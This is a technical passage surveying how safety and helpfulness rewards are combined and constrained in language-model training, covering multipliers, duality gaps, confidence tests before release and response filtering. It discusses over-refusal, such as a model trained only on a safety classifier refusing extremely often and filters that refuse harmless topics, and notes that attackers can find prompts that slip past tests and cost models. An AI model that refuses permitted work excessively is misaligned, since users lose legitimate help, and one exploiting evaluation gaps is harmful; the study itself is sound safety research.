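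This still doesn't show that a fixed weight is inherently better than a multiplier, because the fixed weight was probably also much larger for most of the training. Suppose the runs with a multiplier on the new cost model used Dai and colleagues' third-round settings, a starting value of 1 and a step size of 0.04. On a scale from 0 to 1, an excess of 0.1 lowers $1/\lambda$ by only 0.004 per update, so $\lambda$ would have reached about 5 after 200 updates, while the fixed weight was 20 from the start. Starting the multiplier at 20 or using a larger step size would make the comparison fairer.

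### How laboratories combine the scores

Companies that publish their reward formulas have mostly not used an adjustable multiplier. Some of their formulas use weights, so enough helpfulness can offset a violation, while others use gates that make helpfulness irrelevant once a response is unsafe.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early switch between two reward models. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the switch would have scored the other 45% on helpfulness alone.

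Another weakness of the switch is that it puts both scores on one scale, so a safe response can lose to an unsafe one because it is unhelpful. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 beats a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10, even though the unsafe response gets no credit for helpfulness.

OpenAI introduced a smoother rule with GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, one model scores helpfulness $h$ and another scores safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

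$$\text{reward} = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. Borderline violations have intermediate values of $s$, so helpfulness can partly make up for them. But the product of $h$ and $s$ can't exceed $s$, so a safe response always scores higher if its helpfulness is greater than the borderline response's $s$.

A safe but unhelpful response would earn zero, the same as a severe violation. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by also counting indirect help, so a refusal scores well if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives. For example, when someone asks for the exact current and wiring to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, GPT-5 withholds the numbers but suggests safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. The previous model, o3, answered that request in full and refused only when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

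Tests of the approach used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. In a controlled comparison of two models, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on openly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the model was more helpful. The new training also included different example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product rule.

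The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows why a safety score alone is not enough. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on a safety classifier's verdicts became almost perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. A hybrid reward that also penalized refusals raised the safe rate, as measured by WildGuard, from about 60% to over 97% without the excessive refusals.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a reward that prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On benign prompts, the reward depends on the lowest of three scores, for safety, usefulness and honesty, so a response can't make up for being useless by being extremely safe. Making a response more useful also doesn't raise the reward while safety is the lowest score.

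Four invented responses show how these rules differ. The weighted sum is $h - 0.8\,(1 - s)$, and for the minimum, honesty is assumed never to be the lowest score.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Weighted sum | Switch, untagged prompt | Switch, tagged prompt | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
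| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only the weighted sum ranks the severe violation above the curt refusal. The switch ranks the borderline violation first if the prompt is untagged, and if the prompt is tagged, it scores a useful safe answer and a curt refusal the same. The product and the minimum both rank the safe partial answer first, but if the curt refusal were the best safe response available, both would rank the borderline violation first.

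Other recent systems are closer to using fixed penalty weights. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a reward that covers accuracy, safety, format and helpfulness. A stronger model judges whether a response violates the safety guidelines, and the reward includes explicit penalties for violations. If training adds these penalties to the other rewards, they are fixed amounts that a response can outweigh by scoring high enough on the other criteria.

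The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns safety through separate training tasks, including jailbreaks and software tool use. A judge with the necessary context, such as the real intent behind a jailbreak or the unsafe action in a tool task, scores whether the model rightly refuses or complies. Because these tasks are separate, helpfulness on a coding task can't offset a violation within a single response. The balance between helpfulness and safety presumably depends on the share of safety tasks in training, which makes that share a kind of weight.

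Even if the product rule gives a severe violation a score of 0 no matter how helpful it is, the trained policy can still produce that violation, because training maximizes the average reward. Suppose a helpful refusal earns 0.7 and training includes a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy then lowers the odds of the violation, relative to the refusal, by a factor of $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$. If the reference model gave each response half of the time, the optimal policy would still give the violation about once in 1,100 responses. Because the product always lies between 0 and 1, the factor can be at most $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ at this $\beta$.

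## Nonconvex training and the convergence of the multiplier

The formula for the best policy and the theory of exact penalties both let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. Real training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and the proofs for that case are much weaker.

### Mixtures of policies

Suppose we have two policies and toss a coin before each response to decide which one answers. The mixture is a probability distribution over responses. Its mean reward and mean cost are halfway between those of the two policies, and its KL penalty is at most halfway because KL divergence is convex. If both policies meet the average-cost limit, the mixture meets it too, and its objective is at least the average of theirs. Training over such distributions can't get trapped at a worse policy that meets the limit, because shifting a little probability toward the best policy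 always improves the objective.

If some policy keeps the mean cost strictly below the limit, the same property removes the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest value of the dual function $g(\lambda)$ and the best objective of any policy that meets the limit. Huang and colleagues rely on this result. The best policy $\pi^*$ and the right multiplier $\lambda^*$ then form a saddle point, meaning that $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ and $\lambda^*$ minimizes it at $\pi^*$.

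Averaging the parameters of two networks differs from choosing between the networks by coin toss, and the averaged network's responses may resemble neither original's. The objective is therefore generally not concave in the parameters, and there can be a duality gap.

For example, suppose a network is so limited that it can only always refuse or always give a harmful answer. As before, the harmful answer has reward 2 and cost +2, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −2. With a limit of 0 and no KL penalty, the network's best option is to refuse, for a reward of 0. The Lagrangian is $2\lambda$ for refusing and $2 - 2\lambda$ for the harmful answer. The larger of the two is lowest at $\lambda = 0.5$, where both equal 1, so the duality gap is 1. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss would earn a mean reward of 1 at a mean cost of 0, but this network can't represent that policy. The multiplier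 also never settles, because training favors the harmful answer when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, which pushes $\lambda$ up, and favors the refusal when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, which pushes it down.

### The gap a limited network adds

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, assume that every distribution over responses is within some distance $\nu$, the parametrization gap, of one the network can produce. They prove that the lowest dual value for the network differs from the best value over all distributions by an amount of order $\nu$. The policy's mean reward and mean cost can differ from their optimal values by order $\sqrt{\nu}$, so making $\nu$ a hundred times smaller shrinks this bound only tenfold.

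The closed-form policy shows where a square root can come from. At a fixed $\lambda$, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible score by $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$. Call this shortfall $\eta$, and suppose no cost exceeds $c_{\max}$ in absolute value. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, then gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]\,\big| \;\le\; c_{\max}\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$$

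With $\beta = 0.1$ and costs between −10 and 10, a policy 0.001 points short of the best score could have a mean cost up to 1.4 points higher than the best policy's. A policy could therefore score almost perfectly in training and still noticeably exceed the cost limit.

*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, has a similar theorem. If $\nu$ is zero, the duality gap is zero too, even though the problem is nonconvex in the parameters.

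For a real language model, $\nu$ can't be small if the network has to approximate every possible policy on every prompt. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has about $10^{34{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With about $10^{450}$ possible responses per prompt, there are more ways to assign one response to each of 75 million prompts than there are settings, so some of these policies must be far from anything the network can produce. In practice the network only has to come close to the policies that matter for the limit, and nobody knows how close it comes.

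The theorem by Zhang and colleagues also assumes that training finds the best parameters at each value of the multiplier $\lambda$. Their algorithm alternates between training the policy at a fixed multiplier and adjusting the multiplier, but real training finds the best policy only approximately. The bound therefore describes what the network could achieve under ideal training and doesn't guarantee that an actual run will achieve it.

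### Circling the limit

Even without a duality gap, the multiplier and the policy can circle the solution without converging to it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains this with a game in which one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players move at the same time with step size $\alpha$, each step rotates the point $(x, y)$ around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, so the players spiral outward at any step size.

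Li and colleagues also give a small alignment problem with one prompt and two responses. In the notation used here, a harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 0.7, and a refusal has reward 0 and cost −0.3. If a share $p$ of responses is harmful, the mean cost is $p - 0.3$, so a limit of 0 allows 30%. The reference model already gives the harmful answer 30% of the time, which makes it the best policy, with $\lambda^* = 1$. Using $\beta = 0.05$ and a step size of 0.6 for both updates, the plain method is

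$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + 0.6\,\big[(1 - \lambda_t) - 0.05\,(\ell_t - \ell_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(\lambda_t + 0.6\,(p_t - 0.3),\, 0\big)$$

where $\ell = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The table traces a run from the reference model and $\lambda = 0$. Its last two columns show the optimistic method that Li and colleagues propose, with the same settings.

| Step | $\lambda$, plain | Mean cost, plain | $\lambda$, optimistic | Mean cost, optimistic |
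|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.09 | +0.52 | 1.17 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 2.19 | +0.20 | 1.52 | +0.01 |
| 15 | 1.97 | −0.27 | 1.14 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 1.12 | −0.29 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.24 | −0.28 | 0.83 | +0.09 |
| 30 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 1.12 | +0.06 |
| 36 | 1.19 | +0.52 | 1.07 | −0.05 |

With the plain method, $\lambda$ passes its correct value of 1 at step 6, when 82% of responses are harmful. Because the mean cost is still above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising to about 2.3, which drives the harmful share below 1%. Then $\lambda$ falls back to zero and the cycle repeats.

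### Averages and final checkpoints

Over the first 30 steps of the plain run, the mean cost averages −0.02, just within the limit. This follows from the additive rule. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\alpha$ times the excess, where $\alpha$ is now the multiplier's step size. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(C_t - \tau\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\alpha T}$$

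where $C_t$ is the mean cost of the policy at step $t$. As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero in a long run. The inequality needs no convexity, but it fails if a cap stops $\lambda$ from rising. In the convex case, standard theory adds that the average policy also comes close to the best possible objective.

This guarantee covers the average of all the policies visited. To use it, a laboratory would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. Laboratories normally release one checkpoint, and in the plain run 11 of the first 30 policies exceed the limit. Measuring the checkpoints and choosing among them, as Dai and colleagues did, helps avoid the worst ones. Under a last-iterate guarantee, which is stronger, the final policy itself approaches the solution.

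Near the solution of this small problem, the plain method's behavior depends on its step sizes. With step sizes of 0.6, the swings grow by about 2% per step. If both step sizes are below about 0.24, the KL penalty damps the swings faster than the updates amplify them, but progress can be slow. With step sizes of 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by only about 0.15% per step.

The order of the updates also matters. If the program updates the policy first and then updates $\lambda$ with the new policy's cost, the swings shrink by about 1.5% per step even at step sizes of 0.6. Safe RLHF doesn't get the full benefit because it updates its multiplier using a moving average of the costs of earlier responses.

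Training runs with large models show instability. For example, the multiplier oscillates in Safe RLHF-V, and Huang and colleagues say that methods that train the policy and the multiplier together are often unstable. Their one-shot method avoids this joint training, but it relies on the closed-form policy, which the network may not be able to match.

### Optimistic updates

The method of Li and colleagues, optimistic primal-dual (OPD), keeps a predicted policy and multiplier alongside the actual ones. Each step has four parts:

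1. Predict the next policy by taking a step from the actual policy with the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier by taking a step from the actual multiplier with the previous predicted policy's cost.
3. Update the actual policy from where it was, using the newly predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier from where it was, using the newly predicted policy's cost.

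The policy and the multiplier therefore each respond to where the other is heading. In the table, the mean cost under OPD peaks near step 4 and then swings less and less around the limit.

Li and colleagues prove that, when optimizing over all distributions, OPD's final policy and multiplier converge to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor each step. They assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$. Standard language models satisfy the last assumption when the maximum response length is fixed, but $p_{\min}$ is extremely small.

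For policies with network parameters, the theorem guarantees only that OPD reaches a neighborhood of the solution. It assumes that some setting of the parameters meets the limit with some margin, that small changes in the parameters cause small changes in log-probabilities, and that each policy update has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The size of the neighborhood includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon/p_{\min}^2$. With $10^{450}$ possible responses, the smallest response probability $p_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-450}$, so $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by at least $10^{900}$. For comparison, if every probability is at least $10^{-450}$, the KL divergence between two policies can't exceed about 1,036. For any realistic $\varepsilon$, the theorem therefore gives no useful information about a language model's final checkpoint.

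The proof also has a gap. One step uses a property of convex sets of policies, but the stated assumption is that the set of parameters is convex. A convex set of parameters doesn't guarantee a convex set of policies, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally produce a mixture of their policies.

The language model version of OPD is simpler than the one in the theorem. The policy update is ordinary PPO, and only the multiplier is optimistic. If $g_t$ is the current slope for $\log \lambda$, which is proportional to the excess cost, the program replaces it with

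$$g_t^{\text{OPD}} = 2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If the slope falls from 2 to 1, the corrected slope is 0, so $\lambda$ stops rising before the cost reaches the limit. If the slope falls from 2 to 0.5, the corrected slope is −1, so $\lambda$ already starts to fall. This reduces the overshooting that causes the cycle.

Li and colleagues tested this on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training prompts. OPD met the limit with competitive rewards, while the plain method ended less safe. On the test prompts, OPD scored better for both helpfulness and safety. But Li and colleagues set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, at least 12 times the settings in Safe RLHF, to make the plain method unstable. The experiment is evidence that OPD tolerates large steps better, but it doesn't show that the plain method fails at the usual settings. They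 also measured safety with the same cost model that the policies trained against.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a logarithmic barrier instead of an adjustable multiplier. It adds a penalty of $-\mu \log(\tau - C)$ to the objective, where $C$ is the mean cost and $\tau$ is its limit. The barrier therefore acts like a penalty weight of $\mu/(\tau - C)$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the weight is 1 when the mean cost is 0.1 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.01 below. Training gradually reduces $\mu$, which lets the policy move closer to the limit. For a given $\mu$, the weight depends only on the current cost, so earlier breaches don't keep raising it. The convergence proof that the paper cites covers only box constraints, which keep each variable between two fixed numbers, and its support for language models is experimental. The paper also uses a relaxed barrier, which stays finite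 beyond the limit, so a large enough reward can still offset the penalty.

### What a bounded multiplier proves

Many convergence proofs and training runs keep the multiplier within a fixed range. For example, Du and colleagues let it vary between 0.1 and 10 in one version of their method and between 0.1 and 4 in another. Liu and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on robust general utility that such a range leaves the constrained problem unchanged as long as the range contains an optimal multiplier.

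For a limited network, this condition isn't enough. In the example of a network that can only refuse or give the harmful answer, $\lambda^* = 0.5$. If $\lambda$ is capped at 0.5, the largest possible penalty on the harmful answer is 1. The harmful answer then scores 1 and the refusal scores 0, so the harmful answer is still preferred even though it breaks the limit. The cap would have to be above 1, twice $\lambda^*$, to make refusing the best choice. A fixed penalty weight on the excess would also have to be above 1, so a duality gap can raise the weight needed for the penalty to be exact.

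Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves the objective to first order. Their theorem requires the objective to curve downward as the multiplier changes, but the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier. The worst-case multiplier therefore jumps from zero to its cap when the mean cost crosses the limit, which gives the worst-case objective a sharp corner there. The theorem doesn't cover their language model test, which uses this linear form. It also bounds only an average over all the policies visited, whereas the algorithm returns the last one.

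In that test, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70m with a cost limit of 0 and eight responses per prompt. Before each policy update, they took ten multiplier steps of size 0.5, all using the same batch's mean cost. An excess of 1 therefore raises $\lambda$ by 5 before the policy changes, unless $\lambda$ reaches its cap first. The loss fell and then leveled off over five runs with different random seeds. But the loss combines reward and cost, so it could also level off with the mean cost still above the limit and $\lambda$ at its cap.

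A second algorithm handles objectives that aren't concave in the variable that takes the multiplier's place. It also looks ahead before each update and adds terms that keep each new solution close to the last. Its proof assumes the Minty condition, which requires that there be some solution the update direction never points away from. The condition rules out traps that pull training back toward a bad policy, which are the main difficulty with real networks. Liu and colleagues tested this algorithm only on a small exploration problem with ten states and five actions.

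### Stuck in a harmful region

A stationary point can be a local optimum, which is better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. Training with a penalty on harm can therefore stop at a harmful policy even when a safe one has a much higher score.

Suppose a network can get from a harmful answer to a refusal only by passing through muddled replies, which include the dangerous details and then apologize. These invented scores show what happens as the weight increases:

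| Response | Reward | Cost | Score at $\lambda = 1$ | Score at $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 4 | +3 | 1 | −26 |
| Muddled reply | −3 | +4 | −7 | −43 |
| Refusal | 1 | −1 | 2 | 11 |

The refusal scores highest at both weights. But training that follows the slope of the score must first pass through the muddled replies, which score 8 points below the harmful answer at $\lambda = 1$ and 17 points below it at $\lambda = 10$. Raising the weight makes this barrier larger because the muddled replies have a higher cost than the harmful answer. If their cost were +2, a weight above 7 would remove the barrier. If the policy could represent any distribution over replies, training could avoid the barrier by moving probability directly from the harmful answer to the refusal.

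A larger weight can also fail because training never samples a safe response. The update formula that Liu and colleagues give for a policy with parameters $\theta$ is an average over sampled responses:

$$\frac{1}{NJ}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(-r_{ij} + \lambda c_{ij}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $J$ is the number of responses to each. The program moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes responses with high reward and low cost more likely. A response that the program does not sample contributes nothing to the sum.

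If the policy answers a prompt safely once in 1,000 times, a GRPO group of eight responses includes a safe one only 0.8% of the time. If harmful responses have a cost of 1 and safe ones a cost of 0, every response in the other groups has a cost of 1. None differs from the group's mean, so the cost part of the update for that prompt is zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$. PPO has a similar problem once its critic has learned to predict the high cost. With graded costs, training can still favor the less harmful of the sampled responses, but these samples provide no direct evidence that a safe response would score better.

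This second problem is usually a very slow stretch of training, not a true local optimum. If each update averaged exactly over all possible responses, even a rare refusal would contribute a small amount. But Safe RLHF samples only two responses per prompt in each of three passes, so a refusal with a one-in-1,000 probability has only a 0.6% chance of appearing for a given prompt.

The network's shared parameters can help, because learning to refuse one dangerous request often makes refusals to similar ones more likely. Alpaca-7B already gave safe responses to nearly half of the evaluation prompts, so Safe RLHF had many to learn from overall. A starting model that almost always complies with dangerous requests would produce far fewer safe responses to reinforce, and example refusals would probably help it more than a higher penalty weight. Methods such as SafeDPO don't rely on sampling safe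 responses, because their training pairs already include them.

A stuck prompt affects the multiplier only through the average cost. If that average stays above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising and makes the policy more cautious on other prompts, while its answers to the stuck prompt barely change. If low costs on other prompts offset the stuck prompt's high cost, the result is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe.

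## Checks after training: confidence tests and selection of responses

A trained policy can still exceed its limit, so a developer may want to enforce the limit again after training. The developer can test the policy and withhold it if it fails, or sample several responses to each prompt and return only a response that meets the limit.

### A test before release

The confidence test that Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025 belongs to a method called HC-RLHF, short for High-Confidence Safe RLHF. They split the prompts into two sets, train the policy on one and have it answer the other. If the $m$ test responses have mean cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound on the true mean cost is

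$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a large sample and $\delta = 10\%$. Chittepu and colleagues used 4,000 test responses. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 0.2. With a limit of zero, a policy with a measured mean of −0.3 passes, and one with −0.1 fails. Reward plays no part in the test, so no gain in helpfulness can make up for a failure. (The printed algorithm compares $U$ with zero instead of $\tau$, which would make the test too lenient for a negative $\tau$. This is presumably a slip, because the paper's definition of the limit includes $\tau$.)

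To make a pass likely, training uses a stricter limit:

$$\bar c + K s \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of responses in a training batch. The extra margin is there because the limit is checked many times on the same data during training, so a policy can look safer on that data than it is. With 128 responses per batch, $K$ is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 10, the training target is then a mean cost 5 points below $\tau$, although a margin of 0.2 points is enough to pass the test.

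An ordinary multiplier enforces this stricter limit, but the standard deviation changes how much each response pays. At a given $\lambda$, one more point of cost lowers a response's score by

$$\lambda\left(1 + K\,\frac{c - \bar c}{s}\right)$$

With $K = 0.5$, the penalty for each further point is twice the usual amount for a response two standard deviations above the mean. The penalty per point is zero at two standard deviations below the mean, so an already very cautious refusal gains nothing by becoming more cautious. This should reduce safety compensation somewhat, though the limit still applies to an average.

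### Results for HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues measured how often the method fails on Qwen2-1.5B. They ran it 30 times with $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 10\%$, resampling 1,000 training examples each time, and checked the results on a large separate dataset. No run released a policy that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. The resampled datasets overlap, however, so the evidence is weaker than that. Every policy also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that training with a large margin works but doesn't show that the test stops bad policies.

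A second experiment, on Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples, shows the need for a test more clearly. Chittepu and colleagues trained one policy per method at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). The HC-RLHF policies met all five limits, while the Safe RLHF policies exceeded the two strictest. Training with an adjusted multiplier can therefore produce a policy that exceeds its limit, and a test on held-out data is one way to detect this.

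On all three models, the cost model scored 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. GPT-4o-mini also compared the two larger models with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts per question:

| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

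The leads in harmlessness are borderline for samples of this size, and the stricter training limit alone could explain them. A fairer comparison would give Safe RLHF the same margin, for example by setting $\tau$ to −5.

### What the confidence level means

Under the guarantee, a run that withholds its policy counts as a success. With $\delta = 10\%$, at most 10% of runs should release a policy that breaks the limit, but more than 10% of the released policies can break it. If every run produced a policy slightly above the limit, almost 10% would pass the test by chance, and every released policy would break the limit.

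Retrying also weakens the protection. A developer who trains ten policies just above the limit, and tests each on fresh data, has a 65% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same test data creates another problem, because the developer may start to choose settings that happen to suit that data.

The formula for $U$ is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. With 4,000 responses, this is a reasonable approximation unless a few extreme costs dominate the mean. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which doesn't assume normality but requires known bounds on the cost. If costs lie between −30 and 30, using it increases the margin from 0.2 points to 1.0.

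A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, which do not determine the zero point, the cost that separates safe from harmful responses. The 97% to 99% safe rates therefore have no definite relation to the share of responses labelers would call safe. Retraining the cost model with labels that mark each response as safe or harmful would fix this without changing the test. The guarantee would still cover only the average learned cost, which includes any errors the cost model makes.

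### Rare harm in a small sample

A developer can test the share of harmful responses instead of the mean harm cost. Suppose a judge finds no harmful response among $n$ independent samples. If the true share is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$.

| Responses tested, none harmful | 95% upper bound on harmful share | Harmful responses this allows in 10 million |
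|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 100 |

A policy that gives a harmful response once in 100,000 times has a 97% chance of giving none in 3,000 samples. Over 10 million responses, it would still give about 100. That may be acceptable for many kinds of harm, but probably not for instructions that could kill many people. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples with no harmful responses, which is a lot of human labeling. An automated judge is cheaper, but the bound then applies to how often the judge labels responses harmful.

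Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. They also find that much of the risk often lies in a few prompts. If prompt $i$ produces a harmful response with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful response to $n$ prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

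Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a harmful response half the time and the rest never do. A test of 3,000 prompts, with one response each, has only a 14% chance of revealing the problem. A million prompts would produce about 50 harmful responses.

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast risk over many more prompts. They estimate $p_i$ for each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts help in deciding where to look, but they can be too low, so they can't replace an upper bound.

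### When the prompts change

All of these calculations assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose attacks make up 1% of the test prompts and have a mean cost of +8, while other prompts have a mean of −5. The overall mean is −4.87, below a limit of zero. If attacks rise to half of all prompts after release, the mean becomes +1.5, even though the policy hasn't changed and the test measured the original mean correctly.

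A bound from the test still holds in a looser form if the mix of prompts changes by a limited amount. If no prompt becomes more than $W$ times as common as it was in the test distribution, the harmful share can grow at most $W$-fold. With $W = 50$, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5%. But an attacker can look for a prompt that works and then send it every time. If that prompt had no chance of appearing in the test, $W$ is infinite and the test gives no bound, however many prompts are drawn from the same distribution.

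Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work. They note that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. A developer can add known attacks to the test, but the result then covers only those attacks, in the proportions tested.

### Selection from several responses

A check on each response doesn't depend on how common its prompt is. The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. For CS-RLHF, Pandit and colleagues use the score

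$$r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(c(x,y) - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Unlike the penalty in CS-RLHF training, this penalty applies to each response's own excess, but it still lets reward offset harm. Suppose $\lambda = 20$, the only acceptable candidate is a refusal with reward −3, and a harmful answer has reward 5 and exceeds the limit by 0.3. The harmful answer scores $5 - 6 = -1$, which is higher than −3, so the system returns it.

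Pandit and colleagues prove that the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if at least one candidate meets the limit and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. As in the main CS-RLHF theorem, the proof needs $2R_{\max}$ instead of $R_{\max}$ if rewards can be negative. If no candidate meets the limit, the result doesn't apply, and the system still returns the best candidate even though it exceeds the limit.

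A human expert judged the responses selected from ten candidates for each of 80 prompts. With CS-RLHF, 76 (95%) were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful. With Safe RLHF, 49 (61%) were safe and 44 were both. In a separate test without selection, on prompts apparently from the same collection, reviewers judged 93.6% of CS-RLHF's responses and 64.0% of Safe RLHF's to be safe. The safety rates are about the same with and without selection, so the results give no sign that drawing ten candidates made either policy much safer.

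Pandit and colleagues also warn that a larger $N$ can make the choice worse when the scores contain errors. They propose a softer rule that picks candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. This rule is less sensitive to a single wrong score, but it can return a candidate above the limit even when a safe one is available.

### Strict rejection

A stricter system, like the one Wachi and colleagues studied, first discards every candidate with a learned cost above $\tau$, then compares the rewards of the rest. If no candidate remains, it returns a fixed refusal that the developers have approved. Every other response it returns has a learned cost of at most $\tau$, whatever its reward and however unusual the prompt. This sets a hard limit on each response without using a finite penalty weight.

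The fallback is essential when every candidate fails. If the system returns the least harmful one, the limit no longer holds on the prompts where it matters most. Drawing again until a candidate passes preserves the limit but may take a very long time.

Whether this is practical depends on how often the policy's drafts pass. If 90% pass, the system needs 1.1 drafts on average to find one. If 1% pass, it needs 100 on average, and a batch of ten has no passing draft 90% of the time. Even a batch of 100 has none 37% of the time. Filtering therefore takes far fewer drafts if the policy has first been trained to be safe.

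Rejection can also turn the cost model's false alarms into refusals. If the cost model wrongly rejected 15% of safe drafts at random, it would almost never reject all ten drafts of a response. But if it wrongly flags a whole topic as harmful, it will probably reject all ten, and the user will get a refusal to a harmless question.

Safety hacking also remains possible. Harmful drafts that the cost model scores too low still get through, and attackers can write prompts that lead to them.

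### LARA

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the multiplier to select responses and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and used them to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes the dual function. They then selected from 20 new responses by the score $r - \lambda c$. The table shows the results for Llama3.2-3B.

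| Average-cost limit $\tau$ | Calculated $\lambda$ | Mean cost of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none | limit not reachable |

The calculated weight $\lambda$ met every limit down to −4.5. The weight rises steeply as the limit nears the lowest mean cost that 20 drafts allow. No weight can meet a limit below that, because the model doesn't produce good enough drafts.

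Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a soft constraint on expected cost. It can therefore select a harmful response even when a safe one is available. The thresholds have no fixed meaning, because the cost model was again trained only on rankings. Chittepu and colleagues chose thresholds of −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B based on what each starting model could achieve.

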